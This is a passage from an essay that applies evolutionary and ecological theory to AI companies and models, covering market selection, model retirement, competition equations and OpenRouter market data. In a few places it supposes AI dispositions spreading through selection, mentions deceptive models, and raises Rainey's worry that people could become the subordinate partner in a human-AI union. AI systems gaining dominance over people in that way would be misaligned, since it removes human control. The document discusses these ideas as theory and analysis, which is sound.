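Penrose also objected that biological language gives the growth of firms an "aura of naturalness" and makes it seem inevitable. She cited John D. Rockefeller, who defended the growth of large businesses by comparing them to the American Beauty rose, which blooms fully only if the early buds around it are sacrificed. He called this a law of nature, although a gardener has to remove the buds. Much the same criticism applies to Hendrycks's claim that managers have only a nominal choice of AI agents. Penrose later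 became less hostile to evolutionary economics and, according to Levallois, told Geoffrey Hodgson that she had changed her mind.

### Ten generations of firms

Another objection is that firms compete and sometimes have offspring, but undergo far too little selection to build anything complex. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) makes this argument in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. A company's character depends heavily on its leaders, who cannot divide in two when it creates a new firm. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection more than four generations ago has left almost no trace.

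Companies have also had little time to evolve. By Yudkowsky's figures, a gene that gives a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population, and selection can build on it only after that. Corporations have had ten generations at most. If half of all firms failed in each generation, ten generations could single out one design in about a thousand. But a business that involves 100 independent yes-or-no decisions could take about 10³⁰ forms. Yudkowsky concludes that people design the complex features of companies, and that bankruptcy adds only a little information about which designs work.

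His argument also applies to AI models. Computers copy weights far more accurately than firms copy their character, but even the longest lineages on Hugging Face span only about 40 generations. That is too few for competition among models to have assembled their ability to write or program, which came from training and engineering.

Selection can still have large effects without building anything new. A reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined tiny self-copying machines designed to limit their own reproduction. If one mutant lost that limit, its descendants could spread out of control after a single step of selection. Similarly, if AI systems with a certain disposition left twice as many copies each round as the rest, the disposition would spread from one system in a thousand to about half of them in ten rounds.

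Boudry expects that a drive for dominance would take thousands of generations to evolve. That is reasonable if blind selection has to build the drive from nothing, but much less reassuring if training on human writing has already taught some models to imitate ambition fairly well.

Yudkowsky also discusses a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to prevent self-copying machines from evolving by encrypting their instructions, so that a single copying error would scramble the whole text. No mutant would work, so selection would have no variants to act on. Encryption would do little to stop open-weight models from evolving, because their variation comes from people who fine-tune them on purpose, and those people need weights that they can read.

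### Firms that run on copyable AI

A company that ran mostly on AI would be easier to copy than one that depends on its chief executive. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, suggests that firms could begin to reproduce if their routines, accumulated knowledge and ways of making decisions became part of a portable AI system. Someone could then install the system elsewhere, recruit new staff and create a second firm like the first. He expects such firms to select and train people according to how well they comply with the system.

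Restaurant chains already open branches by following a manual, but a manual omits much of what experienced staff know. A copy of an AI system that had handled every complaint and negotiation for five years might preserve more of that knowledge. That would largely answer the objection that firms copy themselves too inexactly, at least for the part of the business the system handled.

The shortage of generations is harder to overcome. If each firm produced a successor every month, 768 generations would take 64 years. At one generation a day, they would take just over two years, but a new firm also needs customers, contracts and computers, which nobody can copy along with the software. Yudkowsky adds that new firms must keep replacing a large share of the old ones, and that the same traits must keep making firms succeed over many generations. Neither is likely in a market that changes every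 few months.

The copies would also have to differ in ways that last. If a head office sent every copy the same update each night, it would erase those differences, and the copies would be branches of one firm rather than its descendants. Copyable AI removes one obstacle to cumulative evolution among firms and may reduce another. Such firms would probably change faster through deliberate redesign, as in Lo and Zhao's agent-directed case, than by slowly accumulating small advantages.

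### Humans and AI as one individual

If an AI system runs a firm that hires people to serve it, it is unclear whether selection acts on the system, the firm or the people. Rainey proposes counting a combination of parts as an evolutionary individual if it meets Lewontin's three conditions as a whole. A bee colony qualifies because it produces daughter colonies. Human societies do not qualify, according to his earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, even though one society may replace another. He compares that to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain.

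Rules imposed from outside can make a combination pass the test. The earlier paper describes an experiment with 60 small wells, each holding a mixture of red and green bacteria. Every 48 hours the experimenters discarded 30 of the mixtures and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose which mixtures to keep at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every well after 35 rounds. Both colours survived when they kept the mixtures closest to an even balance. The experimenters' rule made the mixture as a whole the unit of selection, even though the bacteria had not evolved to cooperate.

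Rainey thinks a simple rule could do the same for people and AI. The law might require everyone to carry an AI device and require parents to copy the contents of their devices to their children's. Children would then inherit genes and an AI system together. Parents already pass on old phones with their apps and data. If some pairings of person and AI led to more children than others, selection would act on the pairs, and the partners might eventually depend on each other so completely that the law was no longer needed. Rainey and Hochberg make the broader claim in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* that growing interdependence could bring about such a union.

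The proposal gives a sound account of what such transitions would require, but Rainey's description of them as "imminently realizable" is hard to accept. A law could create the pairing quickly, but 35 rounds of selection, which took 70 days in bacteria, would take roughly a thousand years in people. The inherited AI systems would have to remain distinct from one another throughout that time. If a company updates everyone's assistant at once, each child's assistant comes to resemble every other child's, which destroys the heredity the proposal depends on.

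In his 2026 paper, Rainey distinguishes three ways in which people and AI might become bound together. In the first, large AI systems that persist without reproducing could change which people have children, but the combination of people and AI would not itself reproduce. In the second, AI systems that reproduced by themselves could form a partnership with people, as two kinds of microbe once did to produce the complex cell. In the third, children could inherit AI from their parents, as in the proposed law. He considers this last route the clearest case of a lineage making a new part for itself and then reproducing together with it.

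People might not be in charge of such a union. One of the two microbes gave rise to the cell's nucleus, which holds most of the genes. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its own genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, because selection on the combined organism would not depend on which partner had made the other. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that even a true evolutionary individual would need further organisation to count as a single mind.

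A first sign of such an individual would be that a person's AI system resembled their parents' system more than a stranger's. Today, a parent's assistant and a stranger's often run on the same weights.

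## How strongly markets decide which AI firms and models survive

Hendrycks expects managers who let AI make decisions to take business from managers who refuse. This can reshape the industry only if the firms that lose out shrink a lot or close. Economists have debated how strongly markets select among firms since at least 1950, and have measured it in tens of thousands of firms, mostly in manufacturing.

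### Survivors that did not plan to survive

Economics textbooks assumed that firms choose whatever earns the most profit. Armen Alchian, whom Penrose later criticised, objected in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that no firm can know in advance which choice that is. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might praise their foresight. If the stations moved to another road, some of the stranded travellers could set off again, and the traffic pattern would change although nobody had changed route.

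Firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. The survivors can therefore look as if they had worked out how to make the most profit, even if none of them tried. *One analogy can hide another* (2009) describes how both evolutionary economists and defenders of the textbook view came to claim Alchian's paper as their own. But Alchian required only a positive profit for survival, not the greatest possible one. A firm has to beat only its actual competitors, so it can perform poorly and still survive if they do worse.

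A safety test that adds 5% to the cost of every developer's models gives none of them an advantage. If only one developer runs the test, that developer may still survive as long as it remains profitable.

Alchian's argument also lets us predict how an industry will change without knowing its managers' motives. Suppose wages rise and every employer refuses to cut staff. Firms that happen to use less labour will now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them will survive, and the average firm will end up using less labour. Similarly, more expensive computer chips could make the typical AI model smaller even if no developer tried to shrink its models.

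Luck can also keep a firm going for a long time. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, each pair stopping when the loser of the first toss draws level. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred of the million pairs would still be playing after ten years. We can therefore infer little about a firm's skill from its age unless we know how many firms started and what risks they took. OpenAI dates from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021, and many other companies have entered the field, so the survival of these two is weak evidence that their methods are the best available.

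Alchian thought that firms copy whatever seems to have worked for others, rather than acting at random. They do this partly because managers who follow custom are hard to blame, and an imperfect copy sometimes turns out better than the original. He called imitation, innovation and profit the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. Imitation can spread a practice through an industry before any firm goes bankrupt. The pressure Hendrycks describes could therefore change how companies use AI even in a market that selects weakly, if managers believe it selects strongly.

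### Firms that change too slowly

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in *The population ecology of organizations* (1977) that most organisations are too rigid to adapt to their surroundings, which makes it hard for them to copy a rival. Organisations have spent money on equipment and specialists that they cannot easily put to other uses. Their leaders know only part of what happens inside them. A reorganisation usually hurts some departments at once and benefits the whole organisation only later, so those departments resist. Custom also rules out many options. For example, few research universities would give up teaching if student numbers fell.

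If firms can't adapt, an industry changes mainly because some firms close and different ones open. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Hannan thought the frequency of failure supported this view, since organisations that could easily change would not fail so often. He also thought customers encourage this rigidity, because they value reliability, and the predictable routines that make an organisation reliable also make it slow to change.

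The theory led to many studies of births and deaths among organisations. *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (Singh and Lumsden, 1990) concludes that most of the evidence supports a "liability of newness", the tendency of young organisations to fail more often than old ones. Staff at a young organisation are still learning how to work together, and it has to win customers from established competitors. Part of the pattern could arise because the weakest organisations die first, leaving a stronger group of survivors, but at least one analysis that allowed for this still found a benefit from age. *Market Selection Along the Firm Life Cycle* (Bellone, Musso and Quéré, 2008) found that selection in French manufacturing in the 1990s was harsher on young firms. Mature firms could survive a temporary loss of efficiency but not persistently bad performance.

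By the late 1980s, some researchers in this field gave changes within organisations as much weight as births and deaths. AI companies provide good examples of such changes. OpenAI began as a non-profit research laboratory and seven years later released ChatGPT, a mass-market product. Google merged its two main AI laboratories in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's success.

Hannan and Freeman's theory fits AI models much better than AI firms. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, and its developer makes improvements by releasing another version. The population of models therefore changes almost entirely through births and deaths, even while the same few companies remain in business.

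### How much of an industry's progress comes from selection

Economists can measure the two kinds of change separately. They start with an industry's average productivity, often the value that its firms add per worker, and give larger firms more weight. The average can rise because firms improve or because the better firms take a larger share of the industry. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, split the change from one year to the next as follows:

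ΔΠ = Σ s̄ᵢ Δπᵢ + Σ Δsᵢ π̄ᵢ

Here Π is the industry's average productivity, πᵢ is the productivity of firm i, and sᵢ is its share of the industry's workers. A bar means the average over the two years, and Δ means the change between them. The first sum measures improvement within firms, and the second measures the effect of shifts in share between firms. These sums correspond to the transmission and selection terms of the Price equation, respectively.

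Suppose two firms each employ half of an industry's workers. One produces $100 an hour per worker and the other $60, so the average is $80. A year later both firms produce $6 more per worker, and the more productive firm employs 55% of the workers. The average is now $88. Improvement within firms accounts for $6 of the rise, or 75%, and the shift of workers to the more productive firm accounts for the other $2. When firms also open and close, economists add terms for entry and exit. A new firm raises the average if it is more productive than the rest of the industry, and a closure raises it if the lost firm was less productive.

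Dosi and colleagues applied this method to about 36,000 manufacturing firms in four countries, mostly between 2000 and 2007. In the median industry, shifts between surviving firms accounted for 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the United States and 6% in Britain. In Germany the figure was −1%, which means workers moved slightly towards less productive firms. Selection was not consistently strong in particular industries either. Such shifts accounted for 57% of productivity growth in French textiles but reduced it in textiles in the other three countries.

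Their data did not let them measure entry and exit, which can matter a great deal. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001) attributed about a quarter of productivity growth in US manufacturing between 1977 and 1987 to new plants replacing ones that closed. In a later study of US retailing in the 1990s, they found that such replacement accounted for nearly all productivity growth, as new branches of national chains displaced less productive shops. Hannan and Freeman's picture therefore fits retailing much better than manufacturing.

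How strongly markets select in AI depends on whether we count firms or models. If a company replaces a model that solves 60% of test problems with one that solves 80%, an economist who counts firms will record an improvement within a firm, while one who counts models will record one death and one birth. AI models can therefore improve rapidly with very little selection among AI companies.

### Weak rewards for efficiency

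Most theories of competition, including Nelson and Winter's, predict that more productive firms will grow faster. Dosi and colleagues tested this and found that current and past productivity accounted for only 14 to 19% of the variation in firms' sales growth in the median industry of each country. If productivity and growth both followed a bell curve, then at 15%, a firm with an above-median productivity record would have about a 63% chance of above-median growth.

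Nearly all of this effect came from recent changes in productivity. A firm that had just improved tended to grow, but one that had been ahead for years did not keep gaining on its rivals. Large differences in productivity persist among surviving firms, whereas in the simplest models of selection the better firm would gain share every year until it had the whole market. In the average British industry, a firm one standard deviation above the mean was more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below it.

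Other studies also find only a weak link between how well firms perform and how much they grow. *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010) found that more efficient French and Italian firms earned persistently higher profits but hardly grew faster. *Testing the Principle of "Growth of the Fitter"* (Coad, 2007) followed 9,721 French manufacturers and found that past profits raised later growth in sales and employment but lowered growth in value added. *Growth processes of Italian manufacturing firms* (Coad, Rao and Tamagni) found no strong association between rising productivity and later growth. *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) found that productivity helped new US firms grow and survive while profitability hardly did, but together they explained only a modest part of why some firms closed and others survived.

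Selection may be somewhat stronger than these figures suggest, because most studies measure productivity in money. If two bakeries each produce 100 loaves per worker a day, but one sells its loaves at $2 and the other, on a busier street, at $3, the second looks 50% more productive although the two are equally efficient. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, studied industries in which they could observe prices and quantities separately. Efficient producers tended to charge less, so measuring their output in money understated their advantage. Efficiency and demand both affected survival, and earlier studies had understated both effects by not separating them.

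A producer closes when it cannot make enough profit, so its survival depends on demand as well as efficiency. In these industries, new plants were about as efficient as old ones and tended to charge less, yet they remained smaller, probably because they had not yet built a customer base. An AI start-up with a cheap and capable model could easily stay small for the same reason.

Over longer periods, sales have moved towards leading firms. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, found that the four largest firms in the average US manufacturing industry raised their share of sales from 38% to 43% between 1982 and 2012. In retailing, the share rose from 15% to 30%. The leading firms paid out a smaller part of their income as wages, so labour's share of the industry's income fell as they grew, although it changed much less in the typical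 firm. This closely resembles Alchian's prediction about wages, in which an industry changes although few of its firms do.

Economists disagree about how the leaders won. Autor and colleagues mostly credit tougher competition, which rewards the most productive firms. Others suspect that large firms have become better at keeping rivals out, in which case growing concentration would be weak evidence that markets select for efficiency.

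The evidence from manufacturing weakens Hendrycks's claim that managers have almost no choice. Some manufacturers survive alongside competitors three times as productive, so an AI developer could probably survive spending a few per cent more on safety. The same evidence weakens Boudry and Friederich's hope that buyers will drive out careless developers, since markets that are slow to remove inefficient firms may be just as slow to remove dangerous ones. Both conclusions could be wrong for AI, because a factory takes years to expand, while a software company can offer a better product worldwide in a day.

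### AI companies that survive their losses

AI developers have kept growing while losing money, although under Alchian's rule firms with losses disappear. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had revenue of $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the figure a year earlier. Anthropic's operating costs were higher than its revenue. In September 2024 OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion, and investors continued to finance it.

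Most of Anthropic's revenue came from charges for tokens, the pieces of text or other data that a model processes. Each extra request needs computing power, so a popular company can run short of it. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, which turned the previous quarter's operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Without that spending, the same revenue would have produced an operating profit of about $4.4 billion, but Anthropic might have had to turn customers away. The loss is therefore poor evidence that customers were rejecting its models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue still rose 47% over the previous quarter, though it had risen 144% the quarter before.

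Anthropic's net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion. Most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. Such a charge usually arises when a company becomes more valuable, because the shares that lenders can claim are then worth more. Anyone who measured fitness by net profit might therefore mistake a sign of investors' confidence for a sign of failure.

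The company had also committed to $895.4 billion of future purchases and leases, mostly for computing. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments. Anthropic can meet these obligations only if its revenue keeps growing or investors supply the difference.

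Investors and suppliers, as well as customers, therefore influence which AI firms and models survive. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and also sell it computing power, so they have two reasons to keep it in business. Governments also affect which ones survive. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, which limits what Chinese developers can train and run. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered a block on the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot, regardless of demand from Italian users.

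In Boudry and Friederich's terms, much of this selection is guided, because investors choose companies that they expect to succeed. Investors still depend on the market for an eventual return, but they can fund a company for years before then, and during that time its survival depends partly on how well it persuades them. Market selection could then be quite sudden, because a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments may not have time to shrink when sales disappoint, as one with small fixed costs can.

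### How AI companies fail

AI companies have failed for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their models. Builder.ai, a London company that promised to make building apps easy, raised more than $450 million from investors that included Microsoft. In 2025 it sharply cut its estimates of past sales, a lender seized $37 million from its accounts, and it entered insolvency proceedings owing large sums to Amazon and Microsoft for cloud computing. Investors had kept funding it partly because of sales figures that turned out to be wrong.

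Customers had more influence on the fate of Humane, which sold a $699 device that people pinned to their clothes and talked to. Reviewers found it slow and unreliable, and few people bought it. In February 2025 the computer maker HP agreed to buy most of Humane's assets for $116 million, about half of what investors had put in. Humane shut down its servers ten days after announcing the sale. The devices then lost nearly all their functions, even for satisfied owners, because they depended on a service that only Humane supplied.

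Inflection AI is harder to classify. It raised $1.3 billion in 2023. Its chatbot, Pi, had about a million daily users, but the company had not found a way to make enough money from it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff, and agreed to pay about $650 million, largely for a licence to its models. Inflection survived and turned to selling AI to businesses.

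A count of bankruptcies would miss Inflection, although the company lost most of the people who knew its routines. They took their knowledge to Microsoft, where it could spread further. Through this kind of horizontal transfer, an AI company's methods can spread even as the company declines. If those methods include careless testing, the company's decline will not remove them from the industry.

### How a model ends while its maker survives

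Most AI models disappear because their developers replace them. Developers publish schedules for retiring models. Anthropic, for example, promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. After that, customers can no longer use the model and have to switch to another.

Running costs explain much of this turnover. Suppose a developer has to reserve 16 chips to keep an old model available, and each chip costs $2 an hour. That comes to about $280,000 a year, however few people use the model. With a million requests a month, the chips cost about 2 cents per request. If most customers move to a newer model and only 10,000 requests a month remain, the cost rises to about $2.30 per request, and the old model becomes too expensive to keep even though it works as well as before.

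OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was available to software developers for an especially short time. OpenAI released it in February 2025 at $75 per million input tokens. In April it introduced GPT-4.1, which cost $2 and, according to the company, performed as well or better on many important tasks. It withdrew GPT-4.5 from the developer service in July. Customers' willingness to pay influenced the decision, but OpenAI, like a breeder, compared the two models and chose between them.

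Scheduled retirement does not by itself favour one trait over another. If every model lasted 18 months, helpful and deceptive ones would disappear at the same rate. A model's fitness depends more on how much its successors inherit from it than on how long it lasts. A model with few customers could have great influence if its developer used its answers to train the next one.

Retirement also need not be permanent. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, with rare exceptions. A preserved model is like a stored seed, which has no offspring yet but could if someone planted it. Developers cannot enforce the retirement of open-weight models. If Meta stops work on one of its Llama models, people who have already downloaded it can keep running it.

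## Whether there is room for many AI models or only a few

Even a model that its developer cannot withdraw will fall out of use if a rival attracts all its users. Biologists have studied this kind of displacement since the 1930s, when Georgii Gause grew single-celled organisms called *Paramecium* in glass tubes. One species drove out another that ate the same food in the same place, but two species that fed in different parts of the tube both survived.

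### When two competitors can coexist

Ecologists describe such competition with a pair of equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. For two AI models, they read:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂)

Here N₁ is the demand that the first model serves, and dN₁/dt is how fast that demand changes. K₁ is the first model's carrying capacity, the demand it would serve without a rival, and r₁ is its growth rate when it is far below that limit. The overlap coefficient α₁₂ is how much of K₁ each unit of the second model's demand takes up. The symbols in the second equation have the same meanings for the second model.

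The two models can coexist stably if each can grow from almost nothing while the other is at full strength. At full strength, the first model takes up α₂₁K₁ units of the second model's room, so the second can grow only if α₂₁K₁ is less than K₂. Likewise, the first can grow only if α₁₂K₂ is less than K₁.

Suppose the first model could serve 100 units of demand alone and the second could serve 80. If the overlap is 0.9 each way, the first model at full strength takes up 90 units of the second model's room. The second has room for only 80, so its demand shrinks to nothing. If the overlap is 0.6, the first model takes up only 60 units and the second can grow. Demand for the first then settles at:

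N₁ = (K₁ − α₁₂K₂)/(1 − α₁₂α₂₁) = (100 − 48)/(1 − 0.36) ≈ 81

The same formula with the two models exchanged gives about 31 for the second.

At an overlap of 1, every customer of one model would take the place of a customer the other could have had. Two coding models with similar prices and abilities might come close to that, while a small model for phones overlaps much less with a giant one. Less overlap protects a weaker model only up to a point. If the first model improved until it could serve 140 units alone, then even at an overlap of 0.6 it would take up 84 units of the second model's room and drive it out.

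The equations leave out price cuts and moves to another market, neither of which *Paramecium* can make. The second developer could charge less, which would raise K₂, or retrain its model for hospitals, which would reduce the overlap. The equations also leave out returns to scale. They assume that growth becomes harder as a model gets bigger, but a large developer may find it easier, because its customers bring data and other companies build tools for the most popular model. An overlap above 1 is the closest the equations come to this. If both coefficients were 1.3, each model could keep the other out, and the winner would depend on which had the head start.

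### Why a few developers might take most of the market

A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each request then costs 1 cent to answer. A developer with 100 billion requests breaks even at 2 cents each, while one with 10 billion has to charge 11 cents. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on business spending from an investor in Anthropic, estimates that deployed AI brought in $1.70 for every dollar spent on training. By that estimate, training costs were equal to about 59% of revenue, a heavy burden for any developer with few customers.

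This cost seems to keep some firms out. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) counted the companies and groups whose models had appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers software developers hundreds of models through one interface. Between April and December 2025, the number that kept their weights secret stayed at ten, while the number that published their weights reached 75, perhaps because some could modify an existing model instead of paying to train one from scratch.

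The developer of a popular model also learns what customers ask for and where the model fails, which can help with training the next one. It is hard to say how large this advantage is. It did not prevent people from starting to use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro within weeks of its release in 2025, although Google had not been known for leading models until then.

Distribution may matter more. Google can put its Gemini models into its search engine and phones, and Microsoft can add an assistant to its office software. A customer who already has an adequate assistant has less reason to pay for a better one. According to Menlo Ventures, established software companies receive 91% of spending on AI applications for IT departments and 68% for human resources. But companies founded around AI have 96% of the market for coding tools, so an existing customer base helps much less where the new product is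 far better than the old one.

### Why many models might survive

Buyers want different things from AI. A hospital that cannot send patients' records to another company may run an open-weight model on its own computers even if a commercial model gives better answers. A game may need replies in half a second, and a translation agency may care mostly about price.

Demirer and colleagues found that people on OpenRouter used models of very different ability and price for different kinds of work, and that no model led in all of them. They measured ability with an index of test scores on which the best models scored above 0.7. In late 2025 the models people used for programming averaged 0.51, while those they used for translation averaged 0.32. Users paid about $1.40 per million input tokens for work on search-engine rankings and $0.17 for translation.

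They also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which measures concentration by adding up the squares of the competitors' percentage shares. It is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal firms. Translation scored nearly 8,000, about the same as a market split 89% to 11% between two firms. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000, but the index for all uses combined was much lower than for most single uses. Competitive exclusion predicts this pattern if each kind of work is a separate niche, with only one or two models in most niches but more in the market as a whole. The niches are not fully separate, though, since Google's models led in just over half of them.

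Open-weight models allow a stricter test, because different companies can sell access to the same weights. Even identical models can support several businesses. Demirer and colleagues found wide differences in price between sellers of the same model, and estimated that a seller who charged 10% more lost only about 10% of its usage. If only price mattered, the cheapest seller would take every customer. Sellers also differ in speed and reliability, and some ran more than five times as fast as the slowest seller of the same model.

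### Room at the edges

The sociologist Glenn Carroll proposed in the 1980s that market concentration can make room for small competitors. He had studied local newspapers, and his theory of resource partitioning concerns markets with a dense centre, where most customers want similar things, and edges with few customers. Generalist firms compete for the centre because large firms have lower costs there. When some fail, the remaining firms move into the space they left in the centre and neglect the edges, where specialists can then survive.

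Suppose readers' tastes are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Three general newspapers appeal to readers from 15 to 45, from 35 to 65 and from 55 to 85, which leaves 30 points to others. Two of them close, and the remaining one expands to cover 25 to 75. It is now larger than any of the three was, but it leaves 50 points to others. Something similar happened in American brewing, where a few giants came to make nearly all the country's beer and then hundreds of small breweries opened.

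Menlo Ventures' data on AI give Carroll's theory mixed support. The leading AI laboratories' share of business spending on deployed AI rose from 50% to 69% in a year, and open-weight models, many of which serve customers who want something cheaper or more private, grew from 11% to 19% of usage. However, the theory predicts that specialists will operate outside the markets that the laboratories pursue hardest, and the independent companies that sell AI applications do most of their business in three of those markets: coding, general assistants and healthcare.

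One reason may be that a general model can serve small, specialised markets at little extra cost. A newspaper that added pages for every trade and neighbourhood would soon be too expensive to print, but the same language model can draft a contract and explain a knitting pattern. Specialised AI models will probably last longest where a general model can't easily compete, for example where the data is private or the buyer needs to own the weights.

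### How customers switch

In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) examined how use of models on OpenRouter changed when a strong new one appeared. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell as use of the new model rose. Use of rival models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta did not visibly change. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, it was soon used more than any of the models he compared it with, and their use did not fall at the same time.

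Overlap therefore seems to be high between successive versions of one model and low between different developers' models. Price and test scores only partly explain this pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and solved 60.4% of the problems in a well-known coding test, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and solved 72.9%, yet Claude remained more popular. Overlap between developers could still be higher than it seems, because total use of OpenRouter grew about fivefold between January and April 2025, and a rival could have lost many potential customers to a new model without any fall in its own use.

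Competition eliminated AI models quickly in 2025. According to Demirer and colleagues, the ten most-used models on OpenRouter that December accounted for about 60% of usage, and none of them had existed in February. The lead also changed among developers, with Anthropic, Google and xAI each holding it for part of the year.

Among open-weight models, the market became less concentrated as it grew. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found in *State of AI* that DeepSeek's models made up over half of all open-weight use on OpenRouter in late 2024. A year later, no open-weight model had more than about 25%, and five to seven models accounted for most of the use. The newcomer MiniMax gained substantial traffic in a single quarter.

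That is odd if these models are close substitutes, since high overlap should leave one winner. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson asked in 1961 why so many species of plankton live together on the same few nutrients. One of his answers was that conditions in the water change before any species has time to drive out the rest. New AI models may likewise arrive too quickly for the market to settle, so Aubakirova and colleagues seem premature in describing open-weight models' share of roughly 30% as an equilibrium. Demirer and colleagues found that the share peaked in August 2025 and had fallen to about 25% by December.

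*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, comes closest to measuring overlap. Lisk sorted each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value products and followed 20 products for 27 weeks. He estimates that when one product's price rises by 10%, use of another rises by about 1.3% if both are open-weight or both are closed, but by less than 0.1% if one is open-weight and the other closed. This limited substitution between the two groups would explain how closed models keep most of the market although comparable open-weight models cost about 90% less.

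Lisk's estimates need some caution. Individual models on OpenRouter hardly ever change price, so he had to use average prices for groups of models, and those averages also move when customers switch within a group. He also divided the models into only two groups, so he could not have found a similar barrier between, say, coding models and chat models.

### Buyers with more than one supplier

Two competitors can also survive if the same customers buy from both. Fradkin found that users of two popular coding tools, Cline and Roo Code, divided their work among models from several developers. Demirer and colleagues found less of this among businesses that buy models through Microsoft's cloud service. The share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms still did over 90% of their work with one model. Nearly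 all the widely used models on Microsoft's service came from OpenAI at the time, so many of these firms may just have been trying a newer OpenAI model.

More recent figures come from Ramp, a corporate card company that tracks what its American business customers buy. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that 44.8% of them paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for AI of any kind. The first two shares add up to 28.6 percentage points more than the third, so at least 28.6% of the customers paid both developers, which is at least half of those that bought AI.

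Such customers can move their spending easily. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) describes Ramp's customers as switching between models according to performance, price and restrictions on data. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, grew from 4.1% to 6.3% of Ramp's customers in October, and the average price of a million tokens fell by 21% in a month. Neither figure suggests that the two leaders have locked their customers in.

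Kharazian estimates, however, that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers, and that most of that 1% are technology, finance and technical-service companies with similar needs. In Boudry and Friederich's terms, a few breeders with similar tastes do most of the selecting. Models that suit programmers at well-funded start-ups may do well even if most other buyers would prefer different ones.

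### What counts as market share

Whether AI looks concentrated depends on what we count. Business spending on access to models is concentrated and becoming more so. Menlo Ventures puts Anthropic's share at 55%, up from 40% a year earlier. OpenAI rose from 27% to 31%, and Google fell from 21% to 9%. Calculated from these three shares alone, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of concentration would have risen from about 2,800 to about 4,100. Google's fall also shows that wide distribution does not guarantee success with business customers. Open-weight models had 19% of usage but only 4% of spending, because they cost so much less.

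Estimates for consumer chatbots disagree more sharply. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, June 2026) reported that consumers were increasingly choosing Gemini, and *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) described a market that was both growing and splintering. But *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that people still opened ChatGPT far more often in September than the five other chatbots in the comparison combined.

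Figures this far apart can both be correct if they count different things. Suppose 100 people each open ChatGPT nine times a month. Together they also have 110 accounts with other chatbots, and they open each one twice a month. ChatGPT then has 48% of the accounts and 80% of the sessions. The share of sessions probably matters more to a developer that learns from its users' conversations. But a rival hoping to win those users over may only need them to have an account with it already.

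### Start-ups that depend on another firm's model

Many AI products have no model of their own. A start-up may sell a tool for lawyers or programmers that passes each request to a model from Anthropic or OpenAI. Such a company is like an orchid growing on a tree, although the company pays its supplier. It cannot survive without a supplier, but losing one such customer would do a large supplier little harm.

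The supplier can also enter the start-up's market. Suppose a start-up charges $20 a month for a coding assistant and pays its supplier $15 of that for access to a model, which costs the supplier $5 to run. If the supplier launches its own assistant at $16, it keeps $11 from each customer. If the start-up matched that price, it would keep $1 per customer to pay its staff. But the supplier was already making $10 from each of the start-up's customers, so it makes only $1 more from each one it takes over. It gains more by preventing the start-up from moving them all to a rival's model.

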